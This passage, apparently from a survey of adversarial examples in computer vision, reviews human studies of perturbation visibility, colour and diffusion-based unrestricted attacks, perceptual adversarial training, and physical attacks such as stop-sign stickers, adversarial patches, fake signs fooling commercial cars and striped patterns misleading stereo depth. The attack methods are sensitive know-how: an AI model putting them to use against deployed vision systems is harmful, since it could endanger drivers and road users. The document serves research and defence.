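The disruption was much the same for any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the short viewing time doesn't explain it. The size of the perturbation is more important. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 30, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20 levels, while changing every value by 8 levels gives a norm of only about 12. The attacker can also concentrate the change where it helps most. Gaziv and colleagues call the limit low because random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising objects, and because two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. But attacks on robust networks tend to add features that people can see, so a person who reports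 a bird may be describing what the altered picture now shows.

Something similar can happen within the usual limit on very small images. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images to which most of their labellers gave the same wrong label as a robust network did. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at 8 levels on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred categories.

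Robust networks do not necessarily categorise pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which a pair of robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used matched people about half the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one network in each pair could agree with the person, but the result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

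### How often people notice

How often people notice the changes varies widely, even at the same limit. In the largest study here, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people first saw examples of clean and altered images, then judged photographs of birds one at a time. Zhao and colleagues, whose study the previous section described, also showed single images. The face photographs come from *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which used 30 pairs of original and altered pictures at each limit.

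| Limit per pixel value | Birds: altered images spotted | Faces: correct answers | M-Attack-V2: altered images spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 levels | Few | – | – |
| 4 levels | More than half | 35% | – |
| 8 levels | Over 80% | 60.8% | 27.4% |
| 16 levels | – | 88.3% | 42% |

The columns measure different things, so only large differences between them mean much. At 8 levels, people spotted about three times as many altered birds as images altered by M-Attack-V2. Training with examples and seeing each bird in five versions, four of them altered, probably helped the bird viewers. With so many altered images, a habit of answering "altered" would also raise the detection rate. The pattern of the perturbation may matter too, since Zhao and colleagues found large differences between attacks under the same limit.

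Viewers in these studies were asked to judge whether images had been altered. People scrolling through photographs aren't asked this, so they would probably notice fewer alterations. An investigator with the original file could notice more. The form of the question also matters. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such studies, uses a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### Why a norm is a poor stand-in for sight

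Even under fixed viewing conditions, no single norm limit separates visible from invisible changes. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong a change must be before people notice it. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. They could return to the original at any time. The researchers analysed the answers of 42 participants who passed all the attention checks.

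If a norm matched human perception, every just-noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same norm. In the cat photograph, the typical threshold was 35 levels for a block of 8 by 12 pixels but 12 levels for a square of 101 by 101, so the L-infinity norm does not match perception. No norm that adds up pixel differences does either. Any such norm gives the same size to two changes that alter the red value of 288 pixels by the same amount, but people noticed the change at 37 levels when the pixels were around the cat's eyes and only at 62 when they were scattered at random.

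A change that covers more of the image can be harder to see. On the panda, people noticed a change of 6 levels in a central square, but needed 9.5 when every value in the photograph changed. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square. For the one-step attack on the panda, the typical threshold works out at about 4 levels per value. The best-known panda perturbation changed values by only about one level, so that image probably looks unchanged to most people.

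The one-pixel shift described earlier has the opposite mismatch, a large norm but little visible change. People compare shapes and their arrangement, which the shift preserves. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, show two CIFAR-10 images that another team had slightly shifted and rotated. Each still looks much like its original, but the L2 distance between the two is at least 15.83. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of only 1.74.

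Perturbations with the same L2 norm can also look very different. Turning one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture from black to white gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, and changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives almost the same norm. The single-pixel change appears as a bright dot, while the other appears as a faint texture over the whole picture.

A small norm doesn't guarantee that people will still recognise the content either. In a study with 399 people, Sharif and colleagues designed some perturbations to mislead people as well as networks. When they changed about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, people read only 3% of the images correctly. The limit was on how many pixels changed, not by how much, so the attacker could redraw part of a digit. Sharif and colleagues stress that perturbations in earlier papers might still be imperceptible, since those attacks weren't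 designed to mislead people.

The mismatch also affects defences. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained against small pixel changes remained vulnerable to small shifts and distortions of shape, and vice versa. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that learned perceptual distances, which use a neural network to compare images, can closely match how visible a change is. These distances also need to be checked against human judgements.

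### What can be called imperceptible?

At 1 or 2 levels, "imperceptible" reasonably describes the change in most photographs under ordinary viewing, although people may still lean very slightly towards the attacker's label. At 4 levels, whether people notice the change depends on the picture and on how they look at it. The bird viewers spotted most of the altered images, while the face viewers did no better than chance.

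At 8 levels, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, researchers need to test whether the perturbations from their own attack are imperceptible on their own images. Some recent papers no longer claim that they are. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) calls its 8-level perturbations small but notes that a minority are visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations imperceptible at 8, 16 or 32 levels.

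Many attacks on commercial vision-language models limit perturbations to 16 levels. People who look for changes of that size often find them, but they can still name the object in most ordinary photographs. It is therefore usually fair to say that the content is unchanged to people, but not that they see no difference. This may be enough for an attacker who only needs the content to stay recognizable.

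## Recoloured and regenerated images: attacks that change visible properties

Unrestricted attacks put no norm limit on changes to an image. They may rotate the picture, recolour it or have an image generator redraw it, provided that people would still give it the same label. Many papers on these attacks nevertheless describe the results as natural-looking or hard to detect. In *SCOOTER*, Dren Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks on people, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models.

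### Turning and shifting a picture

The simplest attack only moves the picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)

where θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and can simply try many combinations. Engstrom and colleagues used five shifts in each direction and 31 angles, which makes 775 combinations.

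| How the attacker picks the rotation and shift | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random try | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 steps along the gradient | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Following the gradient worked no better than a single random guess. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift change, so a search that only climbs soon gets stuck at a low local maximum. Ten random guesses do far more damage, with only ten queries and no knowledge of the model.

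Rotation pushes the corners of an image out of the frame, but this lost content doesn't explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture and trained networks on the bordered images, yet accuracy under the full search was only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Shifting every colour at once

People tend to name objects by their shape rather than their colour. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used this to design an attack that changes colours but not shapes. They described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). The attack keeps the value fixed and shifts the hue of every pixel by the same random amount. It leaves the saturation unchanged on the first try, then allows a slightly larger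 saturation shift after each failure, stopping after 1,000 failed tries.

For example, a dull red pixel of (200, 100, 100) becomes a dull green (100, 200, 100) if its hue moves a third of the way round the colour wheel. Its value is still 200, but two of its three RGB numbers have changed by 100.

The attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10. More than 14% of images fooled VGG16 on the first try, with only the hue changed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did little better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

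Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) developed a more restrained version, ReColorAdv, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. It applies one function to all the colours in a picture, so pixels of the same colour change in the same way. One limit keeps each colour close to its original, and another makes similar colours change in similar ways, so an attack that lightens green also lightens yellow-green. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that because uniform changes preserve edges and shading, they can be larger than separate pixel changes before people notice them.

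### Choosing plausible colours

A uniform colour shift can turn grass purple. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces cAdv, an attack designed to avoid such colours by using a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes a greyscale picture and hints, which are small patches of colour at marked positions, and fills in the remaining colours.

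The attack first divides the image into eight groups of similar colours and measures the colourisation network's uncertainty about the correct colour for each group. Uncertainty is low for roads, which are nearly always grey, and high for umbrellas, which can be almost any colour. The attack takes 50 hints with the original colours from the groups with the lowest uncertainty, which keeps the colours in those areas roughly the same. It then adjusts the hints and their positions along the gradient until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. This worked on 99.8% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 whose internals the attacker knew.

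When Bhattad and colleagues changed the colouring network without using hints, the colours became unrealistic but more informative about the classifier. In one image, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish. The colours often matched those common in photographs of the target category, which suggests that classifiers rely on colour more than people do.

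Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took plausible colours from real photographs instead. Their attack works as follows:

1. Label the regions of the picture, such as car, mountain and sky.
2. For each region, draw a realistic set of colours from a library built from photographs of the same kind of thing.
3. Blend these sets, in proportion to the area of each region, into one target mix of colours.
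4. Recolour the picture so that its overall mix matches the target.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get 50 versions, and keep the one that does most damage to a surrogate model.
6. Adjust the recolouring slightly along the surrogate's gradient.
7. Start again ten times and keep the best result.

Step 4 changes each pixel's colour x to x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′. Here μ and μ′ are the average colours of the original and of the target mix, and T is a table of nine numbers that stretches and rotates the colours. The regions affect which colours the attack aims for, but the same T applies to every pixel, so the sky in the finished picture may not get a colour suitable for sky.

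Natural Color Fool transfers well between networks. Images it made using ResNet-18, a small network, fooled VGG-19 72.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for Hosseini and Poovendran's attack and 40.8% for cAdv. All three figures are somewhat too high as measures of the attacks' effect, because VGG-19 already mislabelled 11.4% of the unaltered images.

### Redrawing the picture

Many diffusion models compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, remove noise from it over a series of steps, and then expand it into a picture. A small change to the latent can alter a texture or a shape across a whole region. An attacker who searches over latents instead of pixels therefore gets changes that look less like noise.

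*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) introduced DiffAttack, which converts a picture into a noisy latent and alters the latent so that the redrawn picture fools a classifier. It also disrupts the part of the diffusion model that links words to areas of the picture, on the theory that changes that mislead this model will mislead others. To preserve the layout, it keeps the model's internal record of how parts of the picture relate to each other close to the original.

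Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as drawing a picture at random from a suitable distribution. Their method, AdvPP, gives each candidate picture x the weight

p_adv(x) = p_vic(x | target label) · p_dis(x | original picture)

The first factor is large when the classifier's loss for the target label on x is low. The second is large when x is a likely variant of the original image under a generative model adapted to that image. Because the factors are multiplied, an image needs a reasonable score on both. An image with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.06, which is higher than the 0.009 for an image with scores of 0.9 and 0.01.

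ACA, also from 2023, searches the latents for one that produces a misclassified picture. Computing the exact gradient would mean working backwards through every noise-removal step, which needs more memory than is available, according to *SCA* (2024). ACA instead uses a shortcut called the skip gradient, which estimates how the starting latent affects the finished picture without going through all the steps. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) saves time by steering the picture towards an error only in the last ten steps.

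### A definition that people can test

Papers on these attacks often leave open what the altered image has to look like. Fazlija and colleagues propose an exact definition. It assumes that the original has one correct label, that the model gets it right, and that the attack is not defined by a norm limit on pixels. The altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

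- **The content survives.** The label that most people would give is the same as before.
- **The attack succeeds.** The model gives a different label from people.
- **The change is imperceptible.** When people rate how modified pictures look, the average rating of altered pictures differs from that of real ones by no more than a tolerance Δ.

The last condition compares altered pictures with the collection the originals came from. ImageNet has many old photographs with poor lighting and low resolution, so an altered copy may have these faults too.

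Finding no significant difference in people's ratings is not enough to establish this condition, because a less precise study is more likely to find none. Suppose altered pictures score 0.1 points below real ones, and a difference of 0.2 would matter. In a small study with a standard error of 0.2, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, although the true difference could easily be 0.4. In a large study with a standard error of 0.02, the same test finds a significant difference, although it is too small to matter.

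An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is larger than the tolerance in one direction or the other. The ratings count as equivalent only if the data rule out both possibilities. In the example, only the large study would pass.

Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 points on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They chose this value by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. The average rating of real pictures never changed by more than about 0.2, so a smaller difference could be due to the choice of participants.

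### What 346 people saw

Each attack had its own group of 50 to 74 participants, 346 in all. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show they could tell edited pictures from unedited ones. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, and completed six attention checks. The real pictures came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had cleared of watermarks, filters and other signs of editing.

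The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, so they had to make changes that this training did not cover. Participants saw only altered pictures that had fooled the model.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Difference | Altered images GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89% |
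| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest measured difference is more than five times the tolerance, so the changes are visible. Failing the test would not be enough to show this, because a small study can fail for lack of data.

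AdvPP's images came closest to passing as unmodified, but they fooled the model on only about 240 of the 2,966 pictures. Natural Color Fool had by far the highest success rate and the most obvious changes. The attacks in between follow no clear order, and newer methods were not always harder to spot. For example, the hue shift, the oldest and simplest of the six, looked less modified than DiffAttack.

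The attacks change images in different visible ways. Natural Color Fool often tints the whole picture, which fits its use of a single transformation for every pixel, while cAdv leaves patches of odd colour. DiffAttack makes textures unnaturally smooth and garbles printed words. AdvPP sharpens edges and bends the background. ACA produces practically a new picture. Compared with the other groups, the people who rated AdvPP and ACA images also trusted the real photographs less and took longer, averaging about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19.

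These results look worse for cAdv than those from its developers' own study. Bhattad and colleagues showed people an altered picture and its original together for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People picked the altered one 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fazlija and colleagues asked a different question and gave participants unlimited time. They also used a model that was harder to fool, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes. Subtler changes may be enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

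### Can software replace the viewers?

A human study of this kind costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o for at most about $5. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and most of the images from four attacks as modified. But it failed to detect many of ACA's images, and on average it rated AdvPP's as real, although people had rated them as modified. GPT-4o can therefore help identify obvious attacks early, but its ratings can't establish that an attack is imperceptible.

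The standard formulas for image quality did worse. Natural Color Fool had the best combined score of the six attacks across eight measures. Fazlija and colleagues also tried 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original. Even the best of these rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. Papers that rely on such scores alone therefore give little evidence that their changes are hard to see.

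### Why a norm limit does not cover these changes

Most of these changes are far larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. If every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture were the dull red described above, turning it green would change two-thirds of the values by 100 levels, where the usual limit is 8. The change would have an L2 norm of about 17.7, while the largest certificate in the earlier smoothing example was 0.80.

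Raising the norm limit enough to allow a new colour scheme does not help, because it also allows changes that destroy the picture. At a limit of 128 levels, an attacker could turn every picture the same plain grey, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

Filters that remove noise are also poorly suited to stopping recolouring attacks, because the colour changes are smooth. After JPEG compression, 42.6% of cAdv's images still fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 12.7% of those from a standard iterative pixel attack.

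Training under a norm limit can still give some protection against milder changes. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.4% accuracy under ReColorAdv, while one trained against L-infinity attacks had 54.5%. The trained network had only 4.8% accuracy against an attack that bends the picture by moving pixels slightly. Engstrom and colleagues found almost no benefit against rotations and shifts, with 6.0% accuracy after such training and 2.8% without it.

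Hue shifts fooled Mądry and colleagues' network on about nine in ten of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly, but they fooled Fazlija and colleagues' model on only 14.2% of photographs. The difference is probably partly because Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that their model had classified with high confidence. Natural Color Fool still fooled the same model on 92.2% of those photographs, so high confidence protects against some attacks much more than others.

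### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi kept the idea of a limit but changed what it measures. Their distance, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which other researchers had developed, compares how a neural network responds to two pictures:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activity of its neurons at every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the activity so that its L2 norm is 1.
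3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Put all the results for a picture into one long list, φ(x).

The distance is then d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂. Two pictures are close if the network detects similar patterns in similar places, even when many pixel values differ.

To check this against human vision, they showed people an original and an altered picture for a second each, with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. This is a correlation between averages, so it doesn't mean LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular picture.

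Perceptual adversarial training uses the same min-max problem as ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker may choose any altered picture x̃ whose perceptual distance from the original, d(x̃, x), is at most ε. The inner problem is harder because clipping each pixel value to a limit no longer enforces the constraint. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's attack instead subtracts a penalty from the loss it maximizes. The penalty is zero while the distance is below ε and grows steadily above that. Training uses a faster, less exact version of this attack.

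They tested networks on 100 ImageNet categories against five attacks: two pixel attacks (under L-infinity and L2 limits), ReColorAdv, the bending attack, and an attack on the data that JPEG compression stores. The perceptually trained network had not trained on any of them.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | Bending | Recolouring | All five attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
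| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

An image counts as correct under "all five attacks" only if the network classifies it correctly under every one of them. Perceptual training scored more than twice as high as the best of the other methods, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 16.5 percentage points. Its robustness to unfamiliar attacks probably comes from its distance measure, LPIPS. Attacks that people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances, while their norms vary widely, so one moderate limit on LPIPS distance can cover them all.

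On CIFAR-10, the classifier withstood all the attacks on 21.9% of images when it measured distance with its own layers. A network trained directly on every attack in the test withstood them on 21.4% and took about four times as long to train. Using a separate network, AlexNet, to measure distance raised the classifier's score from 21.9% to 27.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 82.4% to 71.6%.

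The perceptual attack at full strength still cut these networks' accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet categories and to at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10. The defence is also designed only for changes that people can hardly see. Its recolouring test used ReColorAdv, which limits how far each colour can move, so there is no reason to expect the same protection against the strong tints of Natural Color Fool.

### Does the attacker need to hide the change?

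Hosseini and Poovendran argue that real attackers can alter an image as much as they like, as long as it still shows the same object. On this view, it matters little that people can spot all six attacks. For example, viewers of the illegal boxing stream described earlier would put up with odd colours if they could still follow the fight.

Fazlija and colleagues' results are compatible with this argument, because the study measured whether people notice editing, not whether they find it suspicious. The instructions told participants to count social-media filters and greyscale pictures as modified, although people see such pictures every day without suspecting an attack. A tinted holiday photograph might get a rating near −2 and still pass without comment on a social network. A moderator looking for attempts to evade a filter would be more likely to suspect it.

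The argument depends on the content surviving, which needs a separate test because participants rated how modified a picture looked, not what it showed. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's images as only vaguely resembling the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. If people can no longer name the object, the classifier's answer may not be an error. Colour can also be part of the content. For example, a hue shift that turns a ripe tomato green changes the correct answer to whether it is ripe.

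If an attacker may make any change that preserves the content, defenders can't use a distance measure to decide what to train against, but they can still train on changes they expect. Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on colour-shifted pictures and raised its accuracy under their attack from 5.7% to 69.1%. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and classified each picture by a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly rotated and shifted copies. Accuracy under the full search over rotations and shifts rose from 2.8% to 82% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that a network trained on one kind of change is likely to remain vulnerable to others.

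## Stickers on a stop sign: conspicuous changes in the physical world

An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera usually has to change something in front of it, such as a road sign, because they can't edit the image file. Most of these changes are visible, and the attacker hopes people will take them for vandalism, decoration or advertising.

### Why physical attacks give up invisibility

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists four obstacles to altering a real sign so that a classifier misreads it. The sign's size and angle in the picture change as a car approaches. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, whereas most digital attacks change every pixel. Printers reproduce colours inexactly. Finally, imperfections in the camera's sensor can hide a perturbation of one or two brightness levels, so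 a physical perturbation must be strong enough for the camera to detect.

An attacker can get around that limit by not printing on the object. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses light that people can't see but many cameras record. It reports targeted success rates of up to 96.1% on German signs and 100% on American ones in the first of three driving scenarios, though these figures come from digital simulations of the light. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera, which leaves the objects in view untouched but requires access to the victim's camera.

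### Optimising over many views

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. Other researchers soon objected that such attacks failed under realistic changes of distance and angle. Anish Athalye and colleagues responded with expectation over transformation, a method that searches for a perturbation that works well on average over many simulated views, instead of the best one for a single picture. They used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle from different angles.

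Suppose an attacker wants the label "speed limit" and has two candidate stickers. With the first, the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.99 head-on but only 0.01 from an angle. With the second, the probability is 0.6 from both positions. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31 for the first sticker and 0.51 for the second. The search minimizes this average, so it selects the second sticker, although the first works better head-on.

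Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs of signs at various distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects. Their method minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + 𝔼[L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)]

Here each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions, t is the label the attacker wants, and 𝔼 is the average over the pictures. Tᵢ turns and scales the perturbation δ to match the sign in that picture. M is a mask, a grid with ones where the attacker may put a sticker and zeros elsewhere. NPS, the non-printability score, grows when δ contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to keeping the perturbation small.

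They chose the mask in two stages. First they let the perturbation cover the whole sign and used an L1 penalty, which favours changing few pixels, to see where it concentrated. Then they placed sticker-shaped masks on those areas and recomputed the perturbation within them. The shapes imitated graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

### What the stop sign experiments found

For the laboratory test, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, then classified every tenth frame of the video. An image counted as a success only if the classifier labelled it as the attacker's target speed limit sign and had labelled the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

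| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Driving past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each laboratory percentage is based on only 15 images, so 66.7% means ten successes. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or less, and in four of those cases the classifier still chose "stop". The method also works on other objects. One sticker made Inception v3 label a microwave "phone" in nine out of ten photographs.

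Eykholt and colleagues trained both sign classifiers themselves, one on 17 kinds of American sign and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. No car maker used either one. They computed the stickers with full knowledge of the weights and cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as it had when they computed the stickers. With less careful automatic crops, the rectangular stickers' targeted success fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The untargeted rates were still 90% and 100%, however, and a car that fails to recognise a stop sign is dangerous whatever it mistakes the sign for.

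A car needs a detector, a model that both finds and identifies signs in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested the early adversarial signs on such models and found that the signs did not fool them. Eykholt's group then improved the method. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes posters and stickers that make a detector mislabel a stop sign or miss it. The earlier failure therefore reflected a weakness in those particular stickers, which had not been designed to fool detectors.

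### A patch that works in any scene

Eykholt and colleagues' stickers belong on one kind of sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that an attacker can put next to any object. They set no limit on how much the pixels inside the patch may change, but the patch covers only part of the picture. The search looks for the patch p̂ that satisfies

p̂ = argmax_p 𝔼[log Pr(t | A(p, x, l, T))]

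where A places the patch on a picture x at location l after a transformation T, such as a rotation or a change of size, and t is again the chosen label. The average is over many pictures as well as many positions, so the patch can't depend on its surroundings. An attacker can make it once and share the file for others to print.

In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a patch the size of a small sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, the same size as the patch, was much less effective. They think that a classifier learns to pick the most prominent object because it has to give one label to a picture of several things, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than a real toaster.

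They had made that patch using VGG16 and four other networks. A patch made with only four of the five networks had to be larger to work reliably against the fifth. The patch fooled a commercial object-recognition app on a phone only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest that colours lost in printing may explain some of this.

"Adversarial Patch" also reports that a patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effect. The paper argues that attackers may not need the disguise, because nobody checks most of the pictures that go into machine-learning systems, and a person who notices the patch may think it is art.

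### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to report a successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers made altered speed-limit signs without access to the system's internals, and the signs consistently fooled it in real driving.

When a team at UC Irvine (2025) later tested published attacks on several commercial systems, the overall success rates were much lower than earlier papers had suggested. The team identified a likely reason, which it calls spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign at a particular location, it typically keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed that location.

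A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the camera takes 30 usable frames as the car approaches, one recognition is enough for the system to remember a sign, and the errors in different frames are independent. An attacker whose stickers hide a real stop sign in 95% of frames succeeds only if the system misses it in all 30:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Now suppose a fake sign fools the system in only 5% of frames. The chance that it does so at least once is

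1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The weaker attack therefore succeeds far more often. Real errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the UC Irvine team found the same asymmetry. Memorisation made hiding a sign harder and faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over frames, which would make a success rate of 84.8% more than enough. That rate might not be enough against a car with this kind of memory if the classifier outputs "stop" for some of the remaining frames.

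*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on fake signs. Its method, DiffSign, uses a diffusion model to draw a picture that people see as a logo or street art but a detector identifies as a particular traffic sign. The attacker could put it on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Earlier diffusion-based pictures often kept the word "STOP", and 68% of participants recognised those as real traffic signs, so a car that stopped for one would be making the same mistake as a person. DiffSign therefore leaves the sign's wording out of the prompt and uses CLIP, the picture-and-caption model described earlier, to steer the drawing away from a recognisable sign.

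DiffSign succeeded 83.3% of the time on average across physical tests with different distances, angles, lighting and signs. It succeeded 97% of the time against the sign recognition in cars from two leading brands, tested with two types of sign. This is strong evidence that at least two products are vulnerable to fake signs. It is consistent with the UC Irvine team's low overall success rates, which included attempts to hide real signs. A car that recognizes a fake sign may not brake for it. In Ma and colleagues' simulator, the fake stop signs caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, but a simulator does not reproduce a particular manufacturer's checks.

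Many researchers still test only on academic models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, put patches along the edges of traffic signs and photographed them from several distances and angles, but the signs were on sheets of A4 paper and the classifiers were academic ones.

### Striped patterns that mislead depth estimation

Some attacks change where a machine locates an object instead of what it calls it. Stereo cameras estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted, which is called the disparity d. The depth is

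Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) gives 0.3 metres as a common value of B for self-driving systems. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a van 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels.

If someone covers the van's back doors with identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, each stripe in the left picture matches several in the right one equally well. The software might compute a disparity of 40 pixels, which puts the van 7.5 metres away, or 20 pixels, which puts it 15 metres away.

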